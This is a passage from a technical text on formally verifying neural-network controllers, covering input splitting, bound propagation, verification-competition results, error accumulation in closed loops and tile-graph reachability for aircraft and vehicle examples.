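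For a tile 2 metres wide in position and 0.2 radians wide in heading, with a lower bound of 0.1 × position + 4 × heading + d, the longest-side rule cuts position. The sensitivity rule cuts heading, because the lower bound changes by 0.8 across the heading range but only 0.2 across the position range. The longest-side rule compares metres with radians, so measuring position in kilometres would reverse its choice, whereas the sensitivity rule gives the same answer in any units. The sensitivity rule doesn't guarantee the better split, because the new linear bounds on each half may differ from the original bound.

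A failed bound can also show which part of a tile still needs work. If the claim is that the output is positive, and its lower bound on the tile 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is x − 0.2, the claim already holds for every x above 0.2. Halving the tile would leave the piece from 0 to 0.5 to check, but trimming it leaves only 0 to 0.2. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to trim tiles this way, and the method is now part of the tool α,β-CROWN. The tool's developers report that trimming can cut problem size and running time by more than half when verifying stability conditions for neural network controllers.

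#### Fixing the sign of a neuron

A verifier can pick an undecided neuron and treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases instead of cutting the tile. The neuron is linear in each case, but the states in each case no longer form a box, and a bound that ignores the sign condition can be loose. In the example, the case x ≤ 0 gives f(x) = x + 1, whose maximum over the whole tile is 2.

The β in α,β-CROWN brings the condition back into the bound. For any β ≥ 0, the term −βx is never negative when x ≤ 0, so adding it to an upper limit keeps that limit valid for every state in this case:

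f(x) ≤ x + 1 − βx.

With β = 1 the right side is 1 everywhere, so the verifier can take its maximum over the whole box without loosening the bound. The verifier can optimise the values of β, as it can the slopes, and any nonnegative value gives a sound bound.

Fixing the signs of neurons' inputs makes verification of a ReLU network complete, because there are finitely many neurons and the network is linear once all their signs are fixed. Cutting the tile suits controllers with a few state variables, since each cut then affects many neurons at once. Image networks can have thousands of input pixels, and halving the range of one changes very little, so verifiers usually split on neurons for these networks. PyRAT, another verifier in the competition, switches between the two methods according to the size of the problem.

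### Cuts that follow the neurons

Cuts parallel to the axes can fail even with two state variables. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example

F(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂ − x₁), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

This network computes the larger of its two inputs, so its output never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2, and linear bounds give 1.5. Splitting the square into smaller squares still leaves one, with side ε, that contains the corner (1, 1). There x₂ − x₁ ranges from −ε to ε, so the neuron is undecided and the upper limit is 1 + ε/2. Adjusting α doesn't help, because this limit depends only on the upper line. The limit stays above 1 however small the square is, so a verifier trying to prove F ≤ 1 never stops splitting. To prove F ≤ 1.01, a corner square with side 0.02 would be small enough.

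Hjort and Rezine cut along the line x₂ = x₁, where the undecided neuron switches. F = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) = x₂ on the side where the neuron is on, and F = x₁ on the side where it is off. Both are at most 1, so a single cut finishes the proof.

Their tool, DCut, does this for a neuron in any layer, using the linear functions that bound its input. One piece contains the states where the lower function is at least zero, so the neuron is on. Another contains those where the upper function is at most zero, so it is off. The neuron can remain undecided only in the strip between them. To bound the network on a slanted piece, DCut rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then encloses the piece in a box along the new axes. The box can include states outside the piece, but DCut keeps the neuron states it has already determined for the piece. In the example, the bound in rotated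 coordinates is still 1.5, but the proof succeeds when DCut returns to the original coordinates with the neuron's state known.

On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut, which makes slanted cuts, needed fewer pieces than ReluVal, which cuts parallel to the axes, in 93.5 per cent of cases. In one case it needed 64 pieces where ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6 per cent of cases, because it solves small linear programs to place each cut and box. Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that the method always terminates, and they leave combining it with α,β-CROWN to future work.

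### How the number of tiles grows

A uniform grid with k divisions in each of n state variables has kⁿ tiles. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 tiles and six give 10¹². A computer that checked a million tiles per second would need about 12 days for six variables and more than 300 years for eight. Halving the side of every tile multiplies the number of tiles by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two variables and 64 for six.

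Adaptive tiling slows this growth. If a fraction p of the tiles fails at each level and the verifier halves every side of those tiles, the next level has p × 2ⁿ times as many tiles to check in n dimensions. In Yang and Rinard's road-camera study, less than 20 per cent of the space needed splitting. With p = 0.2 in two dimensions, each level has 0.8 times as many tiles as the one before, so the checking eventually ends. With the same p in six dimensions, each level has 12.8 times as many. The number of tiles shrinks in six dimensions only if fewer than one tile in 64 fails.

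The difficult states often lie along a surface, such as the boundary where the correct action changes. In a uniform grid with k divisions per variable, a surface in n dimensions passes through roughly kⁿ⁻¹ tiles. With six variables and 100 divisions each, about 10¹⁰ tiles would still need the finest size. That is about a hundredth of the full grid, but the count grows exponentially with the number of variables.

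The reduction is larger when some variables hardly affect the result. If the output depends strongly on only four of the six variables, a sensitivity rule can leave the other two uncut, and the finest grid then has 100⁴ = 10⁸ tiles. At a million tiles per second, the check takes less than two minutes. The running time therefore depends on how many variables strongly affect the network's output and the claim being checked, which a designer may not know beforehand.

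However the verifier chooses the tiles, they must leave no gap. If X is the operating region and T₁, …, T_N are the tiles, the condition is

X ⊆ T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ T_N.

Every state in X must lie in at least one tile. Tiles may overlap or extend beyond X, which takes extra time but is otherwise harmless. Neighbouring tiles should both include their common edge, so a cut at m splits the range from l to u into l ≤ x ≤ m and m ≤ x ≤ u. A program should store that edge once and use the same value for both tiles. If it ends one tile at 0.3 and starts the next at 0.1 + 0.2, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to slightly more than 0.3, the states between those values belong to neither tile. DCut's three pieces cover X because every state has a lower function that is at least zero, an upper function that is at most zero, or a pair with zero between them.

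### Where the solvers stand

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each test instance consists of a network, a time limit and a property to check over a set of inputs, and the tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. In the latest detailed results, from 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. The next results were due at a meeting in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

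α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as it had every year since 2021, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. On the 16 benchmarks of the main track, it settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or about 95 per cent, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now seem to converge on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

The table shows the share of instances that the top three tools solved on control-related benchmarks and, for comparison, on three image benchmarks.

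| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor stability) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | no result | no result |
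| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |

The first verification runs on the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

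LinearizeNN resembles the tile checks of the previous section. The network combines an image surrogate with a taxiing controller, and its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two variables that represent changes in the scene. Each claim is that the controller's output stays within a margin of a given linear function of the state. An extra connection carries the state through to the output, so a verifier can bound the difference between the controller's output and the linear function directly. This avoids the floor on the error bound that separate intervals for the two would impose. All three tools proved 59 of the 60 claims and refuted the other.

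The number of parameters alone does not predict difficulty well. All three tools solved every TLL instance, including those on the largest networks, which have only two inputs and many weights equal to zero. The vision transformers are far smaller but have 3,072 inputs. The rates for the three image benchmarks understate what the tools can do, because the proposers removed images that basic linear bounds could verify. In cersyve, the input set is the whole bounded state space, so the verifier starts with one very large tile. Two of the top three tools left instances unsolved there, even though the networks are small. The cersyve percentages are rough because the benchmark has only 12 instances.

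A high solve rate is useful only if the proofs are right. The correct answer is usually unknown in the competition, and a proof counts as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a wrong proof can go unnoticed. One benchmark avoids this by hiding a counterexample in each of its 50 instances. NeuralSAT wrongly claimed proofs for 12 of them, and another tool, CORA, for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had proposed the benchmark. Across the main track, Kaulen and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from α,β-CROWN. For several other tools, the number of wrong answers depended on whether the scoring allowed for tiny rounding errors in replaying the counterexamples.

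The competition runs each instance separately, which suits a few hard problems better than a million easy tiles. Measured start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds per tool, and α,β-CROWN took 6 seconds. Restarting α,β-CROWN for each of a million tiles would take 69 days in start-up time alone, so a tile-by-tile check has to load the network once and process the tiles in batches. Kaulen and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions.

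The interface that Li and colleagues present in their May 2026 tutorial lets a user limit the running time and the number of rounds of splitting. With a limit of one round, it returns the plain linear bound. A designer can use that setting for a quick pass over all the tiles and keep longer runs for those that fail. Since the R2026a release, engineers can also call the verifier from MATLAB, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates.

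## How output errors on tiles accumulate in the state

To turn an error bound into a limit on the state, the analysis treats the network's error as a disturbance to the reference loop. Fabiani and Goulart did this for a linear plant, and the same step works for any other. Put π(x) = λ(x) + d(x), and the closed loop becomes

x⁺ = f(x, λ(x) + d(x)), with |d(x)| ≤ e.

The analysis no longer needs the network's weights, so its conclusions hold for every controller whose output stays within e of the reference.

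### The accumulation formula

Write F(x) = f(x, λ(x)) for one step of the reference loop, and suppose that two constants ρ and L satisfy

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ ρ|x − y| and |f(x, u) − f(x, v)| ≤ L|u − v|.

If ρ is below 1, the reference loop brings any two states closer together at every step. L limits how much the next state changes per unit of change in the action.

Start the network's loop and the reference loop from the same state. Let xₖ and yₖ be their states after k steps, and Dₖ the distance between them. Then

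xₖ₊₁ − yₖ₊₁ = [f(xₖ, π(xₖ)) − F(xₖ)] + [F(xₖ) − F(yₖ)].

The left bracket compares two actions at the same state. They differ by at most e, so the bracket is at most Le. The right bracket is at most ρDₖ. Hence Dₖ₊₁ ≤ ρDₖ + Le, and since D₀ = 0, the limits on D₁, D₂ and D₃ are Le, Le(1 + ρ) and Le(1 + ρ + ρ²). Summing the series gives

Dₖ ≤ Le(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

If ρ < 1, the deviation never exceeds Le/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, the bound after k steps is kLe, which grows indefinitely. If the two loops start a distance D₀ apart, the bound after k steps has an additional term, ρᵏD₀.

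The formula rests on these assumptions:

- The equations f match the real plant, and the network reads the true state. If modelling and sensor errors can move the next state by up to w, then Le + w replaces Le.
- The constant ρ holds for every pair of states in the operating region, and L for every state there and every action that either controller can take.
- A verifier has proved the error bound e on every tile that the network's loop can visit.
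- Both trajectories stay inside the operating region.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Outside the tiles nothing limits the network's error, so the formula stops applying as soon as the state leaves. In simple cases the same constants can prove that it never does. Suppose the operating region is |x| ≤ r and the reference controller holds the target, x = 0, in place. Then |x⁺| ≤ ρ|x| + Le, and no state in the region can leave it if

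Le ≤ (1 − ρ)r.

The region is then an invariant set. For regions of other shapes, certificate functions can prove the same property.

### One worst bound, or a bound for each tile

With the reference controller u = −2x, the scalar plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u becomes x⁺ = 0.8x, so ρ = 0.8 and L = 0.1. Suppose a verifier has proved an error bound of 0.8 metres per second on the tiles with |x| above 0.5 and 0.2 metres per second on the rest.

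Using only the largest tile error bound gives Le = 0.08. This is below (1 − ρ)r = 0.2, so the vehicle never leaves the operating region |x| ≤ 1, and in the long run it stays within 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 metres of the centre line. A narrower band can't be proved from that bound alone, because a network that outputs 0 at x = 0.4, where the reference gives −0.8, has an error of exactly 0.8 there, and the vehicle would stay at that point forever.

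The tile bounds exclude that network, because x = 0.4 lies in the inner region, where the error is at most 0.2. In the outer region, |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.08. Starting from |x| = 1, the upper bound on |x| falls to 0.88 after one step, 0.784 after two, 0.501 after eight and 0.481 after nine, so the vehicle enters the inner region within nine steps, or 0.9 seconds. There, |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.02. A vehicle at |x| = 0.5 moves to 0.42 at most, so it can't leave the inner region. The upper bound converges to 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 metres and falls below 0.11 metres after another 17 steps.

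The final band is a quarter as wide, although the network and the worst error bound are the same. The large errors do not widen the band here because they occur where the reference action is also large. At a state x, the vehicle is certain to move closer to the line if the error is below (1 − ρ)|x|/L = 2|x|, which is 1 metre per second at the edge of the inner region. If the two bounds were swapped, with 0.2 outside and 0.8 inside, the band would be 0.4 again. Solver time and training data therefore help more on the tiles near the target.

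### Loops that amplify the error

Now let ρ = 1.1 and keep the disturbance of 0.08 per step. After 50 steps the formula allows a deviation of

0.08 × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 93.

If the operating region is |x| ≤ 1, the guarantee ends long before that, at the ninth step, when the limit passes 1. A more accurate network helps little, because halving its error postpones any given deviation by only about seven steps. The same error bound of 0.8 is harmless in a loop with ρ = 0.8 but useless in this one, so an accuracy figure means little unless the loop is also known. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) likewise notes that a small error in approximating a predictive controller does not in general guarantee stability, or even that the state respects its constraints.

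A value of ρ above 1 doesn't prove that the loop is unstable, because ρ depends on how one measures distance. Take the reference loop

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

Every trajectory converges to zero, but the state (1, 1) moves to (1.5, 0.5). If the size of a state is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, then ρ is 1.5 and the formula gives no finite band. If the size is the larger of |x₁|/4 and |x₂|, then ρ is 0.75 and the band is finite. If an action error can shift x₂ by 0.1 per step, the band is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 in this second measure, which allows |x₁| to reach 1.6. Following the two variables separately gives |x₂| ≤ 0.2 and |x₁| ≤ 0.4, so the bound on |x₁| is four times tighter. An aircraft taxiing along a runway has a similar structure, because heading errors build up into position errors. For such plants, using a single distance for the whole state loses a good deal of precision.

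For some reference controllers, no finite ρ exists. A collision-avoidance table, for example, switches abruptly from one advisory to another. Two states on either side of the switch receive different advisories, which move them apart by the same amount however close they started. The accumulation formula doesn't apply in this case, so the analysis has to follow tiles or sets of states instead.

### Choosing the reference to suit the error

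A designer can also fix the permitted error first and then build a reference controller that tolerates it. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) gives the resulting guarantee for model predictive control. If the predictive controller tolerates any action error up to ε, and the network's action is within ε of the predictive controller's everywhere, then the system controlled by the network is stable and never leaves the set of states from which the predictive controller can find a safe plan.

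*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* calculates the safety margin this tolerance requires. At each step the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and it has to keep the plan far enough from every constraint to absorb the drift that action errors could cause. A plan is a fixed list of actions that doesn't react to drift, so the growth factor, a, depends only on the plant. After n steps the drift can reach Le(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1), which is the accumulation formula with a in place of ρ. For the scalar vehicle a is 1, and with e = 0.8 the drift can reach 4 metres after 50 steps, compared with 0.4 metres when the reference controller's corrections are included. The predictive controller can tolerate the larger drift because it makes a new plan at every step, so the drift only has to stay manageable over one planning horizon.

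Even so, allowing for accumulated error can greatly reduce the usable range of states. One example is a drone that moves vertically, with a = 1.05, L = 0.05 and steps of 0.05 seconds. Its thrust ranges from −30 to 30 newtons, and the permitted error is 3 newtons. By the 29th step of the plan, the possible drift is 9.41, including a small allowance for other disturbances. The controller must keep that distance from both ends of each range, which rules out about 31 per cent of the altitude range and 37 per cent of the speed range. In 100 simulated flights, the network's largest error was 1.35 newtons, less than half the permitted error.

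The same work proves its error bound without a network verifier. If the network is within ε₀ of the reference at a training point, and the outputs of the reference and the network change by at most M and N per unit of distance, then the error anywhere within a distance δ of that point is at most ε₀ + (M + N)δ. Balls around the training points replace the tiles. The drone required 1.23 million balls of radius 0.022, and a chemical reactor with four state variables required 6.4 million of radius 0.006. For the reactor, the permitted error was 0.05, while the largest error in 16,000 evaluations was under 0.001. The weak point is M, which comes from finite differences at 10,000 sampled states. The bound can fail wherever the reference changes faster than M between those states.

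### A linear model of the network on each tile

An error bound e allows any error up to that size at every state, but a real network's output usually follows some regular trend across a tile. A finer description fits a linear function to the network on each tile and adds an error term for whatever the line misses:

kx + b + c₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ kx + b + c₂ for every x in the tile.

Take again the tile 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 and the network that computes −3.5x + 0.85 on it, with outputs between −1.25 and −0.9 and an error of at most 0.1. These are three ways to bound the next state:

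| Description of the network | Limits on x⁺ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Output interval | 0.375 to 0.51 | 0.135 |
| Reference plus error of at most 0.1 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Linear model (exact here) | 0.41 to 0.475 | 0.065 |

The output interval is the loosest because, unlike the linear model, it doesn't specify which action belongs to which state. Substituting the linear model into the plant gives x⁺ = 0.65x + 0.085, so on this tile the loop shrinks distances by a factor of 0.65 at each step, faster than the reference loop does. For a network that curves within the tile, the model's error term replaces e, but it only has to cover the curvature. The model also needs no reference controller, so it suits networks that don't copy one.

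A verifier must still prove the error term, because values of c₁ and c₂ taken from sampled states may fail between the samples.

### Continuous control of a taxiing aircraft

In the vehicle example, a controller that acts every T seconds gives ρ = 1 − 2T and L = T, as long as T is below half a second. The final band is Te/(2T) = e/2 whatever the period, because a faster controller makes more errors but each one acts for a shorter time.

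The formula has a continuous-time counterpart, which Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove for boxes that enclose the true trajectory. Leaving out external disturbances, the distance from the trajectory to the ends of the box after t seconds is at most

exp(ct) × w + ℓq(exp(ct) − 1)/c.

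Here w is the distance at the start, c is the rate at which the boxes expand (negative if they shrink) and ℓ is the plant's sensitivity to the action. The quantity q is the gap between the verifier's bounds and the network's actual output, so a tighter verifier reduces it even if the network is a poor copy of its reference. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the formula to decide where and when to split a box. On one benchmark, they report sets 33 per cent more accurate than those from earlier partitioning methods, computed in a quarter of the time.

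Neither formula gives a reason why faster control should be harder to verify, yet tile-by-tile analyses do get worse as the control frequency rises. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, trace this to the error that the analysis itself adds at every step. Their example is a taxi task from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), in which a network steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second from the images of a wing camera. An image surrogate stands in for the camera, and the state consists of the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ. With v for the speed, φ for the steering angle and 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the plant is

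dp/dt = v sin θ and dθ/dt = (v/5) tan φ.

The analysis divides each state variable into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 tiles. The position range is at least 20 metres wide, so each tile is at least 16 centimetres across. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by 9 millimetres in one time step at 100 hertz. But an analysis that tracks only the current tile must allow for the aircraft already being at the tile's far edge, so it allows a move to the next tile at every step. The computed sideways drift can therefore be about 18 times as fast as the real drift.

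ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid the repeated rounding by treating the controller as if it acted continuously. With a linear model on each tile, the closed loop becomes a system of ordinary differential equations with a bounded disturbance. The reachability tool CORA can compute the states these equations reach over a whole time-step and convert the result to tiles only at the end.

The aircraft leaves its tile during the time-step, so the model has to hold over a larger area, whose size depends on the motion that the model is supposed to predict. They simulate random trajectories from the tile, draw a box around the start and end points and enlarge it by a margin. They fit the line over this box and set the error term from the largest and smallest differences between the network and the line. CORA then computes every state that the modelled loop can pass through during the time-step.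 If any lies outside the box, they enlarge the box, fit a new line and repeat until all the states lie inside. The model covers every motion of the real aircraft within the box, and none of the modelled motions leaves the box during the time-step, so the real aircraft stays inside too. This argument holds only if the error term is correct throughout the box.

The table shows the share of tiles from which the analysis finds that the aircraft stays on the runway. For the fixed frequencies, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used a modified version of their own method.

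| Controller | Tiles found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, error terms 10 per cent larger | 83% |

They also checked whether the controller steers the aircraft towards the centre line from anywhere within 9 metres and 10 degrees of it. Under continuous control, the set of reachable tiles shrank to a small area around the centre, but at the higher fixed frequencies it kept spreading. At 100 hertz, the check of the runway property was inconclusive for every tile. The continuous result doesn't cover a 100-hertz controller, which holds each action for a hundredth of a second while the state changes. Covering that case would require another error term for the outdated action.

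The continuous figures also depend on the error terms, most of which remained unproved. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to check whether the network stays within the error term of each linear model. Neither tool could prove or refute this for about 80 per cent of the tiles. Most α,β-CROWN queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit, and nnenum stopped with an error on most tiles. The authors suspect that the cause was the form of the query, which relates the output to the input, while the tools are designed for conditions on the output alone. The claim held for most of the tiles that the tools settled, but a few had counterexamples that exceeded the error term by around 5 per cent, so the authors repeated the analysis with error terms 10 per cent larger. The result changed only from 84 to 83 per cent, which suggests that modest mistakes in the error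 terms would not matter much, but doesn't prove the terms for the unsettled tiles.

Solvers have since become much better at these queries. Sixty of the queries make up the LinearizeNN benchmark, which has been part of the annual verification competition since *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve tools with results on this benchmark, including α,β-CROWN and nnenum, settled all 60 queries when allowed an average of 15 minutes per query. These queries cover a small sample of the 16,384 tiles. The tools refuted one claim, which confirms that an error term taken from samples can be too small.

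## Following tiles through time as a graph

The accumulation formula fails when a controller switches abruptly between advisories, but an analyst can still record which tiles can follow which in a directed graph. The graph has a node for every tile and a link from tile c to tile c′ whenever some state in c might move into c′ in one step.

### Building the graph

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, give a general procedure for a network that chooses from a list of actions:

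1. For each tile c, use a verifier to find A(c), the set of actions that the network can choose somewhere in c.
2. For each action in A(c), compute a region that contains every state the plant can reach in one step from c, allowing for disturbances.
3. Link c to every tile that this region touches.

For a continuous action, A(c) is an interval, and tighter bounds give fewer links. In the vehicle example from the previous section, suppose the tiles are 0.1 metres wide. From the tile 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6, the output interval alone puts the next state between 0.375 and 0.51, which gives three links, including one from the tile to itself. The reference controller with its error bound gives a range of 0.39 to 0.49 and two links. The linear model gives a range of 0.41 to 0.475 and one link.

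The graph also needs a node for everything outside the operating region. That node counts as unsafe, because no bound on the network holds there. If the controller has memory, each node must also include the memory's current state. VerticalCAS uses a different network for each of the nine possible previous advisories, so each node is a tile paired with a previous advisory. The 653,600 tiles therefore give almost 5.9 million nodes.

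Julian and Kochenderfer tried the procedure on the mountain car, a standard control problem where an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the network chooses between pushing left, coasting and pushing right. ReluVal found the possible actions for all 341,523 tiles in 73 seconds, and following the links took a few seconds more. The graph showed that the car reaches the goal from every starting state. Because A(c) doesn't depend on the plant, they could change the plant without running the verifier again. The guarantee still held under disturbances of up to a quarter of the car's full push.

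They also tried to find the actions by running the network at 100 random states in each tile. This took 173 seconds and missed one action in one tile. A single missing action can remove a link that a real trajectory follows, which makes the proof unsound.

### Searching backwards and forwards

To find which tiles might lead to an unsafe state, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* gives each tile a value F(c):

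F(c) = 1 if c overlaps the unsafe region;
F(c) = max F(c′) over all tiles c′ that c links to, otherwise.

A program starts with F = 0 on every tile outside the unsafe region and applies the second line until no value changes. The starting value matters if the graph has loops. For a safe tile that links only to itself, both 0 and 1 satisfy the second line, but 0 is correct because no path leads from that tile to an unsafe one.

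If F(c) = 0, then the system stays safe from every state in c. Suppose instead that a trajectory started in c and reached an unsafe state. Every state along it lies in some tile, and the graph links each tile to the next because step 3 includes every tile that the plant could enter. The last tile overlaps the unsafe region, so its value is 1. The tile before it then also has the value 1, and so on back to c, which contradicts F(c) = 0.

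F(c) = 1 means that a path of links leads from c to an unsafe tile. Each link needs only one state that makes the move, and the state that enters a tile by one link may be unable to leave by the next. The path may then join pieces of different trajectories that the system could not follow in sequence, so the result for c is inconclusive and does not prove that c is unsafe.

In the aircraft taxi problem, many of the inconclusive tiles on the runway lie near its edge, with the aircraft pointing away from the centre line. The aircraft probably has no time to turn back from these states, so some of these tiles are likely to contain real failures.

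The forward search begins with R₀, the set of tiles that touch the starting states. Each later set Rₜ₊₁ contains every tile that a tile in Rₜ links to. If Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ, the set never changes again, so the system is safe at every step if none of the sets R₀ through Rₜ contains an unsafe tile. With finitely many tiles there are finitely many possible sets, so the sequence must eventually repeat. It may cycle through several sets instead of settling on one, and then all of them need checking.

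A backward search gives a result for every starting tile at once, while a forward search shows where the system can be at each moment. For the taxiing aircraft, starting on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, the set of tiles it could be in stopped changing after 16 seconds and covered only a small area near the centre line.

### The cost of rounding to whole tiles

Even with exact bounds on the network and the plant, rounding to whole tiles loses information. The vehicle's reference loop, x⁺ = 0.8x, shows this, again with tiles 0.1 metres wide. The tile [0.2, 0.3] maps to [0.16, 0.24], so it links to itself and to the tile below it. The graph therefore contains a path in which the vehicle stays in this tile forever. In reality the vehicle leaves within two steps, because even from 0.3 it moves to 0.24 and then to 0.192.

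Analysing two steps at once removes the loop. After two steps x becomes 0.64x, so the tile maps to [0.128, 0.192], which lies inside the tile below. However, the verifier must then bound two consecutive evaluations of the network, and the analysis must check separately that the state in between is safe. The same unrolling can help with controllers that take images as input.

Smaller tiles also remove the loop. A tile [a, b] with a > 0 links to itself if 0.8b ≥ a, so to avoid this its width must be less than a quarter of its distance from zero. Tiles nearer the target therefore have to be smaller. The tile that contains the target always links to itself, as it should, because a vehicle at x = 0 stays there.

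For the mountain car, Julian and Kochenderfer split any tile that linked to itself. This produced small tiles where the car is nearly stationary and along a stretch of the slope where its push barely exceeds gravity. With larger tiles, the graph would have shown the car stuck on the hillside.

Rounding up to a whole tile adds at most one tile width, h, to the limit on |x| at each step, so the accumulation formula gives a final band of h/(1 − ρ), or 5h when ρ = 0.8. With h = 0.1 and a start at |x| = 1, the limit falls by 0.1 at each step until it reaches 0.5 and stays there, even though every real trajectory converges to zero. If the analysis takes two steps at a time, the limit falls to 0.2.

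If the same controller acts every T seconds, then ρ = 1 − 2T and the band is h/(2T). At 100 hertz the band is 50h, or 5 metres, which is far wider than the operating region. Because of this effect, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues proved no tiles at that frequency.

### Bounding the probability of failure

The graph includes a link even if the motion it represents is very unlikely. Proving safety may then require unrealistically strict assumptions, such as that the pilot always accelerates within a narrow range. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) attaches probabilities to the outcomes of each action and bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

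Suppose action a has several possible outcomes, and outcome i has probability pᵢ and can lead from tile c to any tile in the set Sᵢ(a). The bound P is 1 on unsafe tiles, and elsewhere

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × max P(c′) over c′ in Sᵢ(a).

For example, suppose a climb advisory has two outcomes. With probability 0.8 the pilot climbs, and the aircraft moves to tiles with bounds of 0.01 and 0.05. With probability 0.2 the pilot descends, and the bounds are 0.10 and 0.30. Using the larger bound in each case, the climb advisory has a value of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. If the network could also advise a descent somewhere in the tile, with a value of 0.07, the tile's bound would still be 0.10, the larger of the two values.

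The formula uses the worst case twice, once for the action and once for the next tile. To reduce the looseness from the choice of action, Katz and colleagues split every tile in which the network can choose more than one action, down to a minimum size. They first evaluate the network at the tile's corners. If the network chooses different actions there, they can split the tile without running the verifier. They also use the corners to decide which sides to cut. For a version of VerticalCAS that includes the intruder's vertical rate, this method took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds for cutting every side and an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

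To reduce the looseness from the choice of next tile, they split a tile again while computing P if one outcome can lead to tiles whose bounds differ by more than a threshold. They also split a tile if its possible actions have very different values. The table shows results for a simplified problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The last column is the largest collision probability among encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

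| Splitting rule | Tiles | Time (seconds) | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where several actions are possible | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also by next tile, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Also by next tile, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Also by next tile, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| By next tile and by action value, both 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

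Splitting by action alone gives a trivial bound of 1. Nearly all of the improvement comes from splitting by next tile, so most of the looseness in this problem comes from rounding rather than uncertainty about the network's output. A uniform grid at the finest size would need 236 million tiles.

For the full problem, the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. The worst case is a tile where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. For level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

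The assumed pilot probably accounts for more of the 0.0473 collision risk than loose bounds do. This pilot follows the previous advisory instead of the current one and, after an alert, accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time. In level flight, the bound was close to the estimated risk for the original table and to the rate in simulations. The guarantee depends on the probabilities assumed for the pilot, and it would not cover one who accelerates in the wrong direction more often.

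### The ACAS Xu networks and the first proofs

ACAS Xu is a harder case because its tables cover a wide range of speeds as well as positions. The seven state variables are the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

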